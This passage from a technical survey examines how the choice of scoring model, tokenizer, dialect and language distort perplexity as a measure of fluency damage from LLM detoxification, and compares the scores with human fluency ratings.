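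The scorer's tokenizer also matters, because perplexity is an average per token. Suppose two scorers give a continuation the same total probability, $e^{-60}$. If one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 24, the perplexity is 20.1 under the first and 12.2 under the second.

### Same-family scorers and shared scorers

Saglam and Kalogerias measured how much the choice of scoring model can matter. They had four models, without any detoxification, continue their 1,199 provocative prompts. They then scored each model's continuations twice, once with a larger model from the same family and once with Qwen3-14B.

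| Model | Same-family scorer | Perplexity, same family | Perplexity, Qwen3-14B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3.1-70B | 3.54 | 4.46 | +26% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 4.28 | 4.09 | −4% |
| Gemma 2-2B | Gemma 2-9B | 3.36 | 5.31 | +58% |
| GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | 4.13 | 5.07 | +23% |

Gemma's score went from best to worst, and Qwen's went from worst to best. The scorer's size cannot explain the whole pattern, because Qwen3-14B is larger than Gemma 2-9B and GPT-2 XL, and a stronger predictor would normally lower perplexity. Llama's scorer went from 70 billion parameters to 14 billion, which may explain part of the rise in its perplexity. The experiment does not separate the effect of training data from that of tokenization.

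Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that each model needs a scorer from its own family. They note that Llama 3.1-8B looks less fluent than the smaller Qwen3-4B when Qwen3-14B scores both, and they say same-family scoring confirms that Llama is more fluent. But Llama's perplexity of 3.54 and Qwen3-4B's 4.28 come from different scorers, so comparing them can't confirm this. The same comparison would also make the smaller Gemma 2-2B more fluent than Llama 3.1-8B.

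Same-family scoring removes the penalty for belonging to a different family than the scorer. *Goodtriever* described it as best practice in 2023, and it works for comparing several detoxification methods on one model, which is mainly what Saglam and Kalogerias do. It does not allow comparisons across families, because each family has a different scorer. The scorers also differ in strength relative to the models they score. Llama's scorer has almost nine times as many parameters as the model it scores, and Qwen's has twice as many.

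Percentage changes can't be compared across scorers either. Saglam and Kalogerias's method raised Llama's perplexity by 47% on these prompts and lowered Qwen's by 2%, but different scorers produced the two percentages, so they are not evidence that the method harms Llama more. The unmodified Llama also wrote something toxic for 62% of the prompts, compared with 30% for Qwen, so the method had more to change in Llama.

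A same-family scorer can also favour the base model over the tuned one. This bias is strongest when the scorer is the base model itself. The base model's outputs then don't diverge from the scorer, apart from the effect of sampling settings, while any change in the tuned model's outputs adds divergence. If both models write equally varied text, the tuned model can at best match the base model's perplexity. *From One to Many* comes close to this case because it detoxifies mGPT and scores the outputs with the original mGPT. A larger model from the same family should have a weaker form of this bias.

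*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* instead scores Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models with OLMo2-13B, which belongs to neither family, because nobody knows in advance how an intervention changes a model's own probabilities. An outside scorer puts every model on one scale, but the scorer's training data may still resemble one family's more than another's.

For side effects, the important question is whether the scorer changes the comparison between the base and tuned models. Saglam and Kalogerias's test cannot answer it, because they rescored only the base models' text. Let $B$ and $T$ be the sources of the base and tuned continuations, and let $\Delta_i$ be the rise in the average total surprise of a continuation under scorer $R_i$. Two scorers then differ by

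$$\Delta_1-\Delta_2=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim T}\left[\log\frac{R_2(X)}{R_1(X)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim B}\left[\log\frac{R_2(X)}{R_1(X)}\right]$$

Changing the scorer doesn't affect the measured percentage change from tuning if it raises or lowers the perplexity of the base and tuned models' texts by the same percentage. For example, the base Gemma's text had 58% higher perplexity under Qwen3-14B than under Gemma 2-9B. If a tuned Gemma's text also had 58% higher perplexity, the measured change from tuning would be the same under both scorers. If the increase were only 40%, a tuned model that showed no change under Gemma 2-9B would have 11% lower perplexity than the base model under Qwen3-14B.

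### Weak scorers, safety-tuned scorers and self-scoring

A scorer weaker than the model under test can penalise correct, specific answers. If a prompt asks for the capital of Burkina Faso, a scorer whose training data rarely included the name Ouagadougou gives the right answer a low probability, and it may give a vague phrase such as "a large city" a higher one. In that case, tuning that made the model vaguer would improve its perplexity.

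*Chainpoll* (2023), a study of how to detect false statements in model outputs, provides some indirect evidence that the scoring model should be stronger than the model that wrote the text. Perplexity had worked well on SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries, which the study attributes to stronger models scoring text by weaker ones. The advantage disappeared when one strong model both wrote and scored the text. The evidence is indirect because the task was to find errors rather than to measure fluency.

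A scorer that has itself undergone safety tuning creates a different problem. It gives toxic text a low probability, so removing toxic text improves the score even if the quality of the writing stays the same. In the earlier invented example, perplexity under an ordinary scorer rose 26% when a model that had been toxic half the time stopped producing toxic text. Suppose a safety-tuned scorer gives toxic continuations a perplexity of 40 and non-toxic ones 20. The geometric mean then falls 29%, from 28.3 for the base model to 20 for the tuned model, so the same change in the text looks like an improvement instead of damage. An untuned scorer is therefore the better choice, even though it gives toxic text a low perplexity.

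Self-scoring, in which each model scores its own outputs, is circular because it measures only how varied those outputs are. Suppose the base model chooses between two replies with equal probability, and the tuned model gives one of them 90% of the time. If each model scores its own replies, perplexity falls from 2.0 for the base model to 1.4 for the tuned model. If the base model scores both sets, perplexity is 2.0 for both. Neither result shows whether the preferred reply is good.

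The main text of *CausalDetox* describes the scorer as the base language model, but an appendix describes it as the model that generated the text. These could be the same model with the intervention switched off, which would avoid the circularity but favour the unaltered model. Most of the paper's models are also instruction-tuned, and such training often includes safety examples. Small changes in perplexity are harder to interpret than large ones, but the score did register severe damage. When the intervention was too strong, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose from 9.4 to 71.8 and its fluency rating fell from 1.83 to 0.30 out of 2.

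### Is mT5 a suitable scorer?

Li and colleagues needed a scorer for 17 languages and chose mT5-XL. A model card from PaddleNLP, a software library, describes mT5 as a multilingual version of T5, trained on web text in 101 languages. None of the six models that Li and colleagues tuned is from the same family as mT5, so none has the advantage that Qwen had above.

The difficulty is that mT5 was trained to fill gaps in text rather than to continue it. It has an encoder, which reads a whole input at once, and a decoder, which writes an output token by token. In training, the encoder reads a text with short spans replaced by numbered markers, and the decoder learns to write each marker followed by the missing words. Given "The cat ___ the mat", it should supply "sat on".

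The decoder predicts each token from the encoder's input and the tokens before it. It can therefore assign a probability to a continuation given its prompt, and the perplexity formula still applies. But a 20-token continuation with nothing after it differs from most of the gaps the model was trained to fill, which are a few tokens long and usually have text on both sides.

The input format also matters. Researchers could put the bare prompt into the encoder and score the continuation directly in the decoder, or they could end the prompt with a gap marker and start the decoder's text with the same marker, which is closer to the training task. Without the marker, the decoder may give the first real word a very low probability. If that probability is 0.0001 instead of 0.05, the perplexity of a 20-token continuation rises by 36%. Li and colleagues describe the score as conditioned on the prompt,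 which fits both formats. Anyone comparing new results with theirs should therefore take the format from their published code.

A penalty of this kind would affect base and tuned outputs about equally, so it would not by itself produce the 13% to 37% rises they found. However, it does mean that their raw scores shouldn't be compared with scores from GPT-2. A model trained mainly on short gaps may also give unreliable scores for whether the fifteenth word of a continuation still fits the prompt. Scoring the same outputs with a multilingual model trained to continue text would test this. mGPT and BLOOM are obvious candidates, but each would give better scores to the outputs of its own base version.

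### Dialect and register

Scorers also give higher perplexity to language varieties that are legitimate but rare in their training data. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured this with tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. The researchers split each sentence in two and scored the second half given the first half in the same dialect. The table shows the results for six instruction-tuned models on 2,000 pairs.

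| Scorer | African American English | Standard English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 123.9 | 26.7 | 4.6 |
| Phi-3 Medium (14B) | 85.8 | 20.6 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 82.8 | 23.3 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill (32B) | 142.8 | 28.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 133.4 | 56.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 67.7 | 15.5 | 4.4 |

The bias remained even when the context was in the dialect. After an opening in African American English, all six models still gave the standard continuation a lower perplexity than the one in the same dialect as the opening.

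Part of the gap probably also arises because people wrote the tweets, while Google's Gemini wrote the standard versions. Machine translation tends to remove slang and unusual spellings along with the dialect. The same study had Gemini translate the standard versions back into African American English. Scoring those back-translations would show how much of the gap remains when a machine has written both versions.

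Older studies avoid the machine translations. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher model, found higher perplexity on tweets from an African American-aligned collection than on tweets from a White-aligned one at every model size. Larger models did better on both, but the gap did not close, so a bigger scorer may not solve the problem. These tweets were not matched for content. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), Deas, Grieser and colleagues used matched texts, with the mainstream versions written by people. When they masked parts of each text, perplexity differed most between the two varieties on verb phrases, where many of the dialect's grammatical features appear.

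Social class has a similar effect. *Classist Tools* (2024) scored speech from British and American shows with Llama 2 and Mistral-7B and found lower perplexity for speakers of higher social class.

A dialect penalty can distort the comparison between a base and a tuned model. Suppose a scorer gives a perplexity of 100 to continuations in African American English and 25 to standard ones, a ratio within the range above. Suppose also that the base model writes 10% of its continuations in the dialect. If tuning raises that share to 20%, perplexity rises by 15%, more than Li and colleagues reported for their larger BLOOM model. If tuning removes the dialect, perplexity falls by 13%, an apparent gain like the one discussed earlier for UDDIA.

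*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes an improvement that a scorer could penalise. The researchers adjusted the models' activations so that the models would match the dialect of the context. Three native speakers compared continuations of 200 openings without knowing which came from the adjusted model. They judged the adjusted version more natural in 63% of cases and the original in 11%. An ordinary scorer may well give the adjusted continuations higher perplexity.

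The adjustment is less effective at correcting the scorer itself. It lowered Phi-4's perplexity on the dialect from 123.9 to 107.4, which is still almost four times its perplexity on standard English.

### Checking a result with several scorers

To check whether the result depends on the scoring model, researchers can save outputs from the base model and every tuned version, then score the same continuations with several models. These scorers should come from different families, and none should have undergone safety tuning. At least one should be unrelated to the model under test, and at least one should be stronger than that model. Because the scorers' tokenizers differ, researchers should compare the change in total surprise per continuation as well as the change in perplexity.

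The raw scores can differ between scoring models, but the direction of the change in perplexity after tuning should be the same, and so should the order of the tuned versions. An invented example shows how the results might look.

| Scorer | Base model | Tuned version A | Tuned version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 18 | 21 (+17%) | 24 (+33%) |
| Second family | 25 | 28 (+12%) | 31 (+24%) |
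| Third family | 22 | 21 (−5%) | 26 (+18%) |

Version B's perplexity rose under all three scorers and was higher than A's under each. A's perplexity rose under some scorers but not all, so a study should not report A's change as either damage or improvement without other evidence.

*Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) ran a check of this kind by rescoring the same outputs from two diffusion models, MDLM and DiDi-Instruct, with both GPT-2 Large and Qwen3-8B-Base. The two scorers ranked the models and settings almost identically (correlation 0.98), and both gave DiDi-Instruct lower perplexity in all eight comparisons. A language model judging quality rated MDLM higher in seven of them and rated the two equal in the eighth. DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible sentences, which can lower its perplexity under both scorers.

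Agreement between scorers therefore rules out a quirk of one scorer, but not a bias they all share. The six models in the dialect study would also have agreed. Researchers can check for shared biases by also scoring texts for which they know the right result, such as matched sentences in two dialects, or a normal continuation and a copy with one phrase repeated. If every scorer gives the repetitive copy a lower perplexity, their agreement is weak evidence that a tuned model has improved.

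## Can the scores be compared across languages?

*Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* reports the perplexity of the multilingual model aya-expanse-8B on 100 non-toxic sentences in each of nine languages. Before any safety tuning, the model's perplexity was 9.25 in Hindi, 17.74 in English and 86.83 in German. If these scores were comparable across languages, the model would be about twice as good at Hindi as at English and nine times as good at Hindi as at German. That would be surprising, since multilingual models usually do best in languages with plenty of training text.

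On 300 toxic sentences per language, the same model scored 8.51 in Hindi and 78.92 in German, so the gap does not come from an unusual sample. The sample did make a large difference for BLOOM 7.1B, another model in the study, whose perplexity on toxic Spanish sentences was 14.65 in one set and 145.82 in another.

The model under test computed these perplexities itself, so they are not output perplexities in the usual sense. The researchers gave it the instruction "Complete the sentence:" followed by a sentence, and the paper does not state whether the perplexity covers that sentence or the model's completion. A perplexity over the given sentence would be a fixed-text perplexity, while one over the completion would have the circularity of self-scoring described earlier.

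The study mainly tested whether detoxification in one language carries over to others. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 300 non-toxic sentences in one language and tested it in all nine. On the 300 toxic sentences per language, training on Spanish lowered aya-expanse-8B's average toxicity score from 22.2 to 12.4, and training on German lowered it to 13.3. Training on Hindi or Chinese raised it to about 30. The researchers concluded that detoxification transfers best between languages that share a script and are well represented in the model's original training data.

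The study's figures only partly support its claim that perplexity worsened most in Hindi and Russian. Averaged over the nine versions of aya-expanse-8B, perplexity on toxic sentences rose from 8.51 to 21.15 in Hindi and from 9.75 to 28.48 in Russian. But most of this rise came from the version trained on Spanish, which reduced toxicity the most but had by far the worst perplexity, at 100 in Hindi and 156 in Russian. Without that version, the average rise was about 30% in Hindi, Russian and English alike.

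### One sentence in two languages

Suppose a model assigns a total surprise of 30 nats to both an English sentence and its Hindi translation, so it predicts the two equally well. If the tokenizer cuts the English sentence into 10 tokens and the Hindi sentence into 20, the English average is 3 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of 20.1, and the Hindi average is 1.5 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of 4.5.

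Such differences are common because most tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of symbols that occur most often in a corpus. A language that makes up much of the corpus gets long tokens, often whole words, while a rarer one gets short fragments. The later fragments of a word are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, so they add little to the text's total surprise but count fully towards its length.

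Token counts could explain the gap between Hindi and German in the figures above. The total surprise would be equal if the Hindi sentences had twice as many tokens as the German ones. But the study does not report token counts, and the Hindi and German sentences may be about different things, since each pair matches a toxic sentence with a neutral one in the same language. Token counts are less likely to explain the gap between German and English. For the totals to be equal, the German sentences would need about two-thirds as many tokens as the English ones, and tokenizers seldom use fewer tokens for German than for English.

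An obvious remedy is to divide the total surprise by something that does not depend on the tokenizer. Let $S$ be the total surprise of a text in nats, $b$ its number of bytes and $c$ its number of characters. Then

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{S}{b\,\ln 2}\qquad\qquad\text{bits per character}=\frac{S}{c\,\ln 2}$$

The factor $\ln 2$ converts nats into bits. Lower is better for both, as with perplexity.

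Scripts differ in how many bytes, the units in which computers store text, they need per character. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three, according to the survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026). In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, what a reader sees as one unit can consist of a consonant and several added signs, at three bytes each. Chinese needs few characters, however, because each one carries much more meaning than a letter.

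The table extends the example to a Chinese translation with the same total surprise of 30 nats, or 43.3 bits. The counts are invented but realistic.

| | Tokens | Characters | Bytes | Perplexity | Bits per character | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 50 | 50 | 20.1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hindi | 20 | 50 | 130 | 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 12 | 15 | 45 | 12.2 | 2.89 | 0.96 |

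The model predicted all three sentences equally well, but it scores best on Hindi by perplexity and bits per byte. By bits per character, it scores the same on Hindi and English and more than three times worse on Chinese.

### A test of six metrics

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) measured how far these effects distort real comparisons. The study used 50 small models with the GPT-2 architecture, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, from 8,192 to 81,920 tokens. Each model was trained on roughly 20 million words in one language, taken from a parallel corpus, in which every sentence has a translation in all the other languages. Because all the models were trained on the same content, unequal training data could not cause the differences between their scores.

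The researchers computed six metrics on FLORES-200, a set of sentences translated into more than 200 languages. One was mean reciprocal rank, which is based on how high the model ranks the correct token among all possible tokens, rather than on the probabilities. Another was sentence-level negative log-likelihood, the total surprise of a sentence without any division. They then checked whether text length could predict each metric.

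| Metric | Measure of length | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Tokens | −0.93 |
| Average surprise per token | Tokens | −0.93 |
| Mean reciprocal rank (higher is better) | Tokens | 0.89 |
| Bits per byte | Bytes | −0.94 |
| Bits per character | Characters | −0.81 |
| Sentence-level negative log-likelihood | Tokens | −0.19 |
| | Bytes | 0.14 |
| | Characters | −0.38 |

Across the 50 models, perplexity had a correlation of −0.93 with the number of tokens each model's tokenizer produced. More tokens went with lower (better) perplexity, and ranking the models by token count alone gives almost the same order as ranking them by perplexity. In every language, a smaller vocabulary improved the score because it split the text into more tokens. Larger models, trained on about 400 million words each of English, Chinese and Arabic, showed the same pattern.

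None of the three correlations for sentence-level negative log-likelihood was statistically significant. This is fairly reassuring for tokens, where the test used 50 models. For characters and bytes, the test used only ten languages, too few to tell whether a correlation of −0.38 reflects a real, moderate relationship or none at all.

The original GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English text, had a lower perplexity on FLORES-200 in Russian (9.45) than in English (49.77), but its total surprise per sentence was higher in Russian (249 nats) than in English (99 nats). These figures imply about 110 tokens per sentence in Russian and 25 in English. Russian takes more tokens because GPT-2's tokenizer has few Russian words and splits the text into small fragments. A grammar test confirms that the ranking by total surprise is the right one. Given pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail,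 GPT-2 assigned the higher probability to the correct sentence 97% of the time in English and 43% of the time in Russian. Guessing would give 50%.

The study found the same problem in BLOOM, one of the models that Li and colleagues detoxified. BLOOM's training data included no Russian, but of the four languages tested, its perplexity was best in Russian. Chinese had the second-largest share of the training data among the four, 18%, but scored worst in bits per byte and bits per character. Only sentence-level negative log-likelihood ranked the languages by the amount of training text. *Apples to Apples?* therefore recommends this metric, provided the sentences mean the same thing in each language.

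### Does equal meaning make a comparison fair?

Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, doubt that parallel text is enough to make scores comparable across languages. A language model assigns probabilities to wordings, and the same meaning can have many wordings. They took about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions collected by earlier researchers: two independent translations and a heavy paraphrase of each. They scored the English with an English model and the German with a German one, both trained on translated proceedings of the European Parliament.

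If the choice of wording does not matter, the English sentence should score either lower than all four German versions or higher than all four. The English score instead fell between the German ones for 47% of sentences when measured by average surprise per token, and for 50% when measured by bits per character. Results with a single multilingual model were similar. These rates are close to the 60% expected by chance if the English score were equally likely to take any of the five places.

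Averages over the whole set seemed more reliable at first. The four German sets averaged between 6.43 and 6.64 nats per token, and English averaged 6.91, so English appeared harder to model than German in every comparison. But Poelman and de Lhoneux then regrouped the German sentences, putting the lowest-scoring version of each into one set and the highest-scoring into another. These sets averaged 5.89 and 7.23, so whether German appeared easier or harder to model than English depended on which set a researcher used.

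The regrouping shows an outcome that is possible but unlikely. No translator picks the most predictable wording 2,000 times in a row by accident, and the four original sets agreed with one another. The result for single sentences is more worrying in practice, because it means a comparison based on a few dozen examples is close to worthless.

*Apples to Apples?* repeated the experiment with the two German translations but not the paraphrases. English had lower total surprise than both translations and than the regrouped easiest and hardest sets. When measured by perplexity, whether English or German scored lower depended on the translation, especially with larger vocabularies. Rankings were unstable with samples of up to 100 sentences, but about 500 sentences were enough to stabilise them.

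The study acknowledges that including paraphrases might have changed its result, but argues for leaving them out because they often differ in content. "Can you play chess?" may be a question about whether someone has a board or the time, while "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowing the rules. The two studies therefore disagree partly about whether a difference in surprise between two such sentences is an error of the metric or a real difference in what they convey. They also tested different things, since Poelman and de Lhoneux's consistency tests used averages per token or per character rather than sentence totals.

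Sentence totals have their own weakness, because a wordy translation raises the total even if the model knows the language well. In Poelman and de Lhoneux's models trained on United Nations documents, French had a lower average surprise per token than English, but it did badly on metrics based on the total because the French translations were long.

Shani and colleagues recommend metrics per character, per byte or per morpheme (the smallest meaningful part of a word) as more robust than perplexity. This conflicts less with the findings of *Apples to Apples?* than it seems to. Perplexity changes with the tokenizer, so dividing by bytes or characters instead of tokens helps when comparing two models of the same language. Between scripts, however, the number of bytes itself differs, and Shani and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the survey that this distorts comparisons. The correlation of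 −0.94 suggests that the distortion is too large to ignore.

Even within one language, bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show with models that have learned nothing. Such a model gives every token in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens the same probability, $1/V$. If the tokenizer cuts a text into $N$ tokens, the total surprise is

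$$S=N\ln V$$

A larger vocabulary lowers $N$ and raises $\ln V$, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, bits per byte was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The best size was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian, and for Chinese the score was still improving at a million tokens. None of these models is useful, so a fair metric should give them all the same score.

The same objection applies to sentence-level negative log-likelihood, because for a given text it is bits per byte multiplied by a constant. The objection also applies to comparisons between languages under a single scorer. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, a scorer that gave every token equal probability would assign 124 nats to the English sentence of 10 tokens and 249 nats to the Hindi one of 20. This effect probably explains part of GPT-2's high total for Russian. It should shrink as the scorer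 learns a language, because the scorer can then easily predict the later fragments of each word.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a metric can have any two of three desirable properties, but not all three: only the true probabilities get the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models tie. Sentence-level negative log-likelihood is still the best of the six metrics for comparing languages, but the evidence supports using it only for large differences averaged over hundreds of sentences, not for fine rankings.

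### Information parity

Some studies express the total as a ratio. Information parity, which Tsvetkov and Kipnis introduced in 2024, divides the total surprise of an English text by the total surprise of its translation into language $L$:

$$\mathrm{IP}(L)=\frac{S_{\text{English}}}{S_{L}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model predicts both versions equally well, and lower values mean that it does worse in $L$. GPT-2's totals of 99 and 249 nats give Russian a parity of 0.40. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025), which used parity to compare models from Chinese and Western developers, cites evidence that it predicts performance on language tasks better than metrics based only on token counts. Because parity is a ratio of sentence totals, it has the same strengths and weaknesses as those totals.

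Parity can also rise misleadingly when a model forgets some of its English. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) warns of this for models adapted to a single new language, and safety tuning could have the same effect, particularly if the training data are in English. Suppose the base model assigns 100 nats to the English version of a text and 125 to the Hindi version, a parity of 0.80. If tuning raises the English total to 110 and leaves the Hindi total unchanged, parity rises to 0.88. Hindi seems to have improved, although the model has only become worse at English. The study avoids this by taking the English total from a separate, fixed model, and a safety study could use the base model's English total in the same way.

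### Free continuations do not share a meaning

All these remedies need texts that mean the same thing in every language. They can therefore help with fixed-text perplexity, where researchers choose the text, but not with output perplexity, where each model writes its own continuations. Even if the prompts are translations of one another, as in the 17-language experiment, a German continuation may turn to football while the Hindi one continues the threat in the prompt. A difference in total surprise then reflects the subject as well as the language.

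The usual limit of 20 tokens makes this worse. If the model's tokenizer needs twice as many tokens for Hindi as for English, 20 tokens might hold 15 English words but only seven or eight Hindi ones. The Hindi continuation then has less room to finish a sentence, go wrong or become toxic. A limit in words or characters would be closer to equal, though the amount of content in a word also varies between languages.

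Researchers could machine-translate every continuation into English and score the translations. This would let one scorer handle all the text, but a good translator turns clumsy sentences into fluent ones, so the translations could look fine even if tuning had ruined the model's Hindi grammar.

The base and tuned models can still be compared within one language, under one scorer. The number of bytes per letter and the scorer's general difficulty with the language are roughly the same for both models, so they largely cancel. If the score for a model's Hindi continuations goes from 9 to 11 after tuning, under a competent scorer, something about the continuations has probably changed, even though neither number can be meaningfully compared with an English score.

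The size of the change is harder to compare across languages, even as a percentage. Suppose tuning raises the total surprise of each sentence in the first example from 30 to 33 nats. Perplexity rises from 20.1 to 27.1 in English (35%) and from 4.5 to 5.2 in Hindi (16%). The same change in total surprise looks less than half as large in Hindi because the tokenizer spreads it over twice as many tokens. The relative change in total surprise avoids this problem, since it is 10% in both languages. It equals the relative change in the logarithm of perplexity as long as the number of tokens stays the same. The comparison is still fair only if the continuations in the two languages hold similar amounts of content.

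### What can still go wrong within one language

Tuning can change the number of tokens in a sentence by changing its words. If a tuned model replaces a common one-token insult with a polite expression that the scorer splits into two tokens, a 10-token sentence becomes an 11-token one. If the total surprise stays at 30 nats, perplexity falls from 20.1 to 15.3, or by 24%, even though the sentence as a whole is just as predictable. The change in total surprise, recommended earlier for comparing scorers, would correctly be zero.

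Spelling can have a similar effect. Shani and colleagues note that Arabic and Hebrew writers can include or omit vowel marks, and that people often write South Asian languages in Latin letters as well as their own scripts. If insults in a Hindi model's training data are mostly in Latin letters, detoxification might push the model towards Devanagari. The text being scored would then have a different script and a different number of tokens before and after tuning, although it would be Hindi in both cases.

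A scorer that models a language poorly may also fail to detect damage. GPT-2 did no better than chance on Russian grammar, so its perplexity might hardly change if a tuned model began to make agreement errors in Russian. The low score of 9.45 doesn't reveal this weakness, because it mostly reflects how easy it is to predict fragments of Cyrillic letters. A multilingual scorer such as mT5 covers far more languages, but its accuracy in each of them needs checking too.

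Such a check is not difficult. MultiBLiMP, the collection behind the Russian result, has pairs of correct and incorrect sentences in many languages, most of which test whether a verb agrees with its subject. A scorer that cannot distinguish the correct sentences from the incorrect ones in a language is unsuitable for that language. According to *Apples to Apples?*, however, the number of pairs ranges from 4,615 in Old Russian to 7 in Gujarati, and languages such as Chinese have no verb agreement to test. For these, researchers could shuffle some of the words in ordinary human sentences and see whether perplexity rises clearly.

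Finally, a tuned model may answer in a different language from the prompt, for instance because its safety training was all in English. Suppose a scorer gives Hindi continuations a perplexity of 9 and English ones 18, close to the figures at the start of this section. If the tuned model switches to English for 20% of Hindi prompts, the geometric mean rises by 15%. If German continuations score 87 and the model switches just as often, the mean falls by 27%. Users would see the same fault in both languages, but in the scores it would look like damage in Hindi and improvement in German. The scorer would also give the switch between languages a low probability, which would raise both means somewhat.

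Language identification software can find outputs in which the model switched languages. Researchers can then report how often this happens and compute perplexity only for the remaining outputs. Excluding the switched outputs without reporting their number would hide a serious failure, since a user who writes in Hindi may not be able to read a reply in English.

### Averaging over languages

Studies often reduce many languages to one number. As with averages over texts, a plain mean of raw perplexities gives the highest scores most of the influence. Suppose perplexity rises from 10 to 12 in one language and falls from 80 to 76 in another. The plain average falls from 45 to 44, an apparent improvement. But the first language got 20% worse and the second only 5% better. Averaging the logarithms of the two ratios gives

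$$\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\tfrac{12}{10}+\ln\tfrac{76}{80}\right]\right)\approx 1.07$$

which is a rise of about 7%.

This happens with real data. The table shows aya-expanse-8B's perplexity on non-toxic sentences before and after fine-tuning on German, calculated from the changes listed in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*.

| Language | Before | After | Change |
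|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 13.89 | 15.75 | +13% |
| Arabic | 14.42 | 18.40 | +28% |
| Chinese | 27.27 | 17.84 | −35% |
| English | 17.74 | 28.93 | +63% |
| German | 86.83 | 31.16 | −64% |
| Hindi | 9.25 | 20.14 | +118% |
| Russian | 8.76 | 25.68 | +193% |
| Spanish | 80.80 | 25.78 | −68% |
| Ukrainian | 12.88 | 16.10 | +25% |
| Plain average | 30.20 | 22.20 | −26% |

The study reports the plain average, which improved by 26% even though perplexity rose in six of the nine languages and nearly tripled in Russian. German and Spanish made up 62% of the sum before tuning, so changes in those two languages determined the result. Averaging the logarithms instead gives a rise of about 4%.

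Neither figure is a good description of what happened. The 4% rise is small only because large increases and large decreases nearly cancel. Some of the decreases may not be improvements in the model's general ability. The model had just trained on 300 neutral German sentences from the same collection as the test sentences, so a lower perplexity on German is to be expected.

A median over continuations pooled from several languages has the weakness described earlier: perplexity could double in one language without moving it.

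For these reasons, a table with one row per language is more informative than any average, and Li and colleagues' separate plots for each language are more useful than their single figure per model. If a study needs one number for a safety decision, the largest rise in any language is a sensible choice, because an improvement in Spanish doesn't help Russian speakers. With nine or 17 languages, one may show a large rise by chance, so researchers should confirm it on a second set of prompts.

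## Do human raters and model judges agree with the score?

Better scorers and separate results for each language make perplexity more reliable, but people have to read the outputs to find out whether a reader would notice the change it measures. Liu and colleagues hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare DExperts with four other systems. These were plain GPT-2 Large, GeDi, PPLM (Dathathri and colleagues' steering method) and DAPT, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on non-toxic web text.

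They drew 120 of their 10,000 non-toxic prompts and sampled two pairs of continuations for each prompt and rival system, 960 pairs in total. Three raters judged every pair, choosing which continuation was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more topical, or calling the two equal.

Raters found DExperts and GPT-2 equally fluent, although the perplexity of DExperts was 27% higher. With 240 pairs, the experiment could have missed a small loss of fluency.

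### Small gaps and large gaps

The experiment on emotional tone described earlier covers a wider range of perplexities, because its raters compared DExperts with GPT-2 and four other systems, on 60 pairs each. They found the positive continuations from DExperts more fluent than those from every other system, including CTRL, a model that takes a code for the desired kind of text.

| Rival | Rival's perplexity | DExperts' perplexity | Better by perplexity | Better by raters' fluency |
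|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.28 | 45.83 | GPT-2 | DExperts |
| DAPT | 30.52 | 45.83 | DAPT | DExperts |
| CTRL | 43.79 | 45.83 | CTRL | DExperts |
| GeDi | 58.41 | 45.83 | DExperts | DExperts |
| PPLM | 142.11 | 45.83 | DExperts | DExperts |

Perplexity agreed with the raters in only two of the five comparisons, though the perplexity figures also cover neutral prompts. When the task was to turn positive prompts negative, GeDi had a perplexity of 84.11 and DExperts had 45.91, and raters found GeDi's fluency much worse. Liu and colleagues attribute PPLM's very high average perplexity to occasional continuations with extreme scores, and a rater who reads 60 texts may see few of those.

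The raters' answers may also be biased. They judged tone, fluency and topic on the same screen, so a rater who had just marked a sentence as the more positive one may have judged its grammar more leniently. The same could happen with toxicity.

*Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar mixture of agreement and disagreement. The paper's method, FGDILP, has the model write several continuations of a prompt and label the toxic ones. It then puts those texts in front of the prompt, measures how each kind of toxicity changes the model's activations, and steers away from those changes. An earlier method, SDVTR, uses a single negative instruction instead.

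Three students with a relevant background compared FGDILP with three other methods, on 50 prompts per comparison and three texts per method for each prompt. On toxic prompts, FGDILP's perplexity was 22.91, 51% higher than SDVTR's 15.18, yet the students found FGDILP more fluent. They also clearly preferred it to DAPT, whose perplexity was almost the same at 24.46. GeDi removed more toxicity than FGDILP, but the students found it less fluent, which is consistent with its higher perplexity of 49.20. This suggests that these raters could separate fluency from toxicity when the difference was large.

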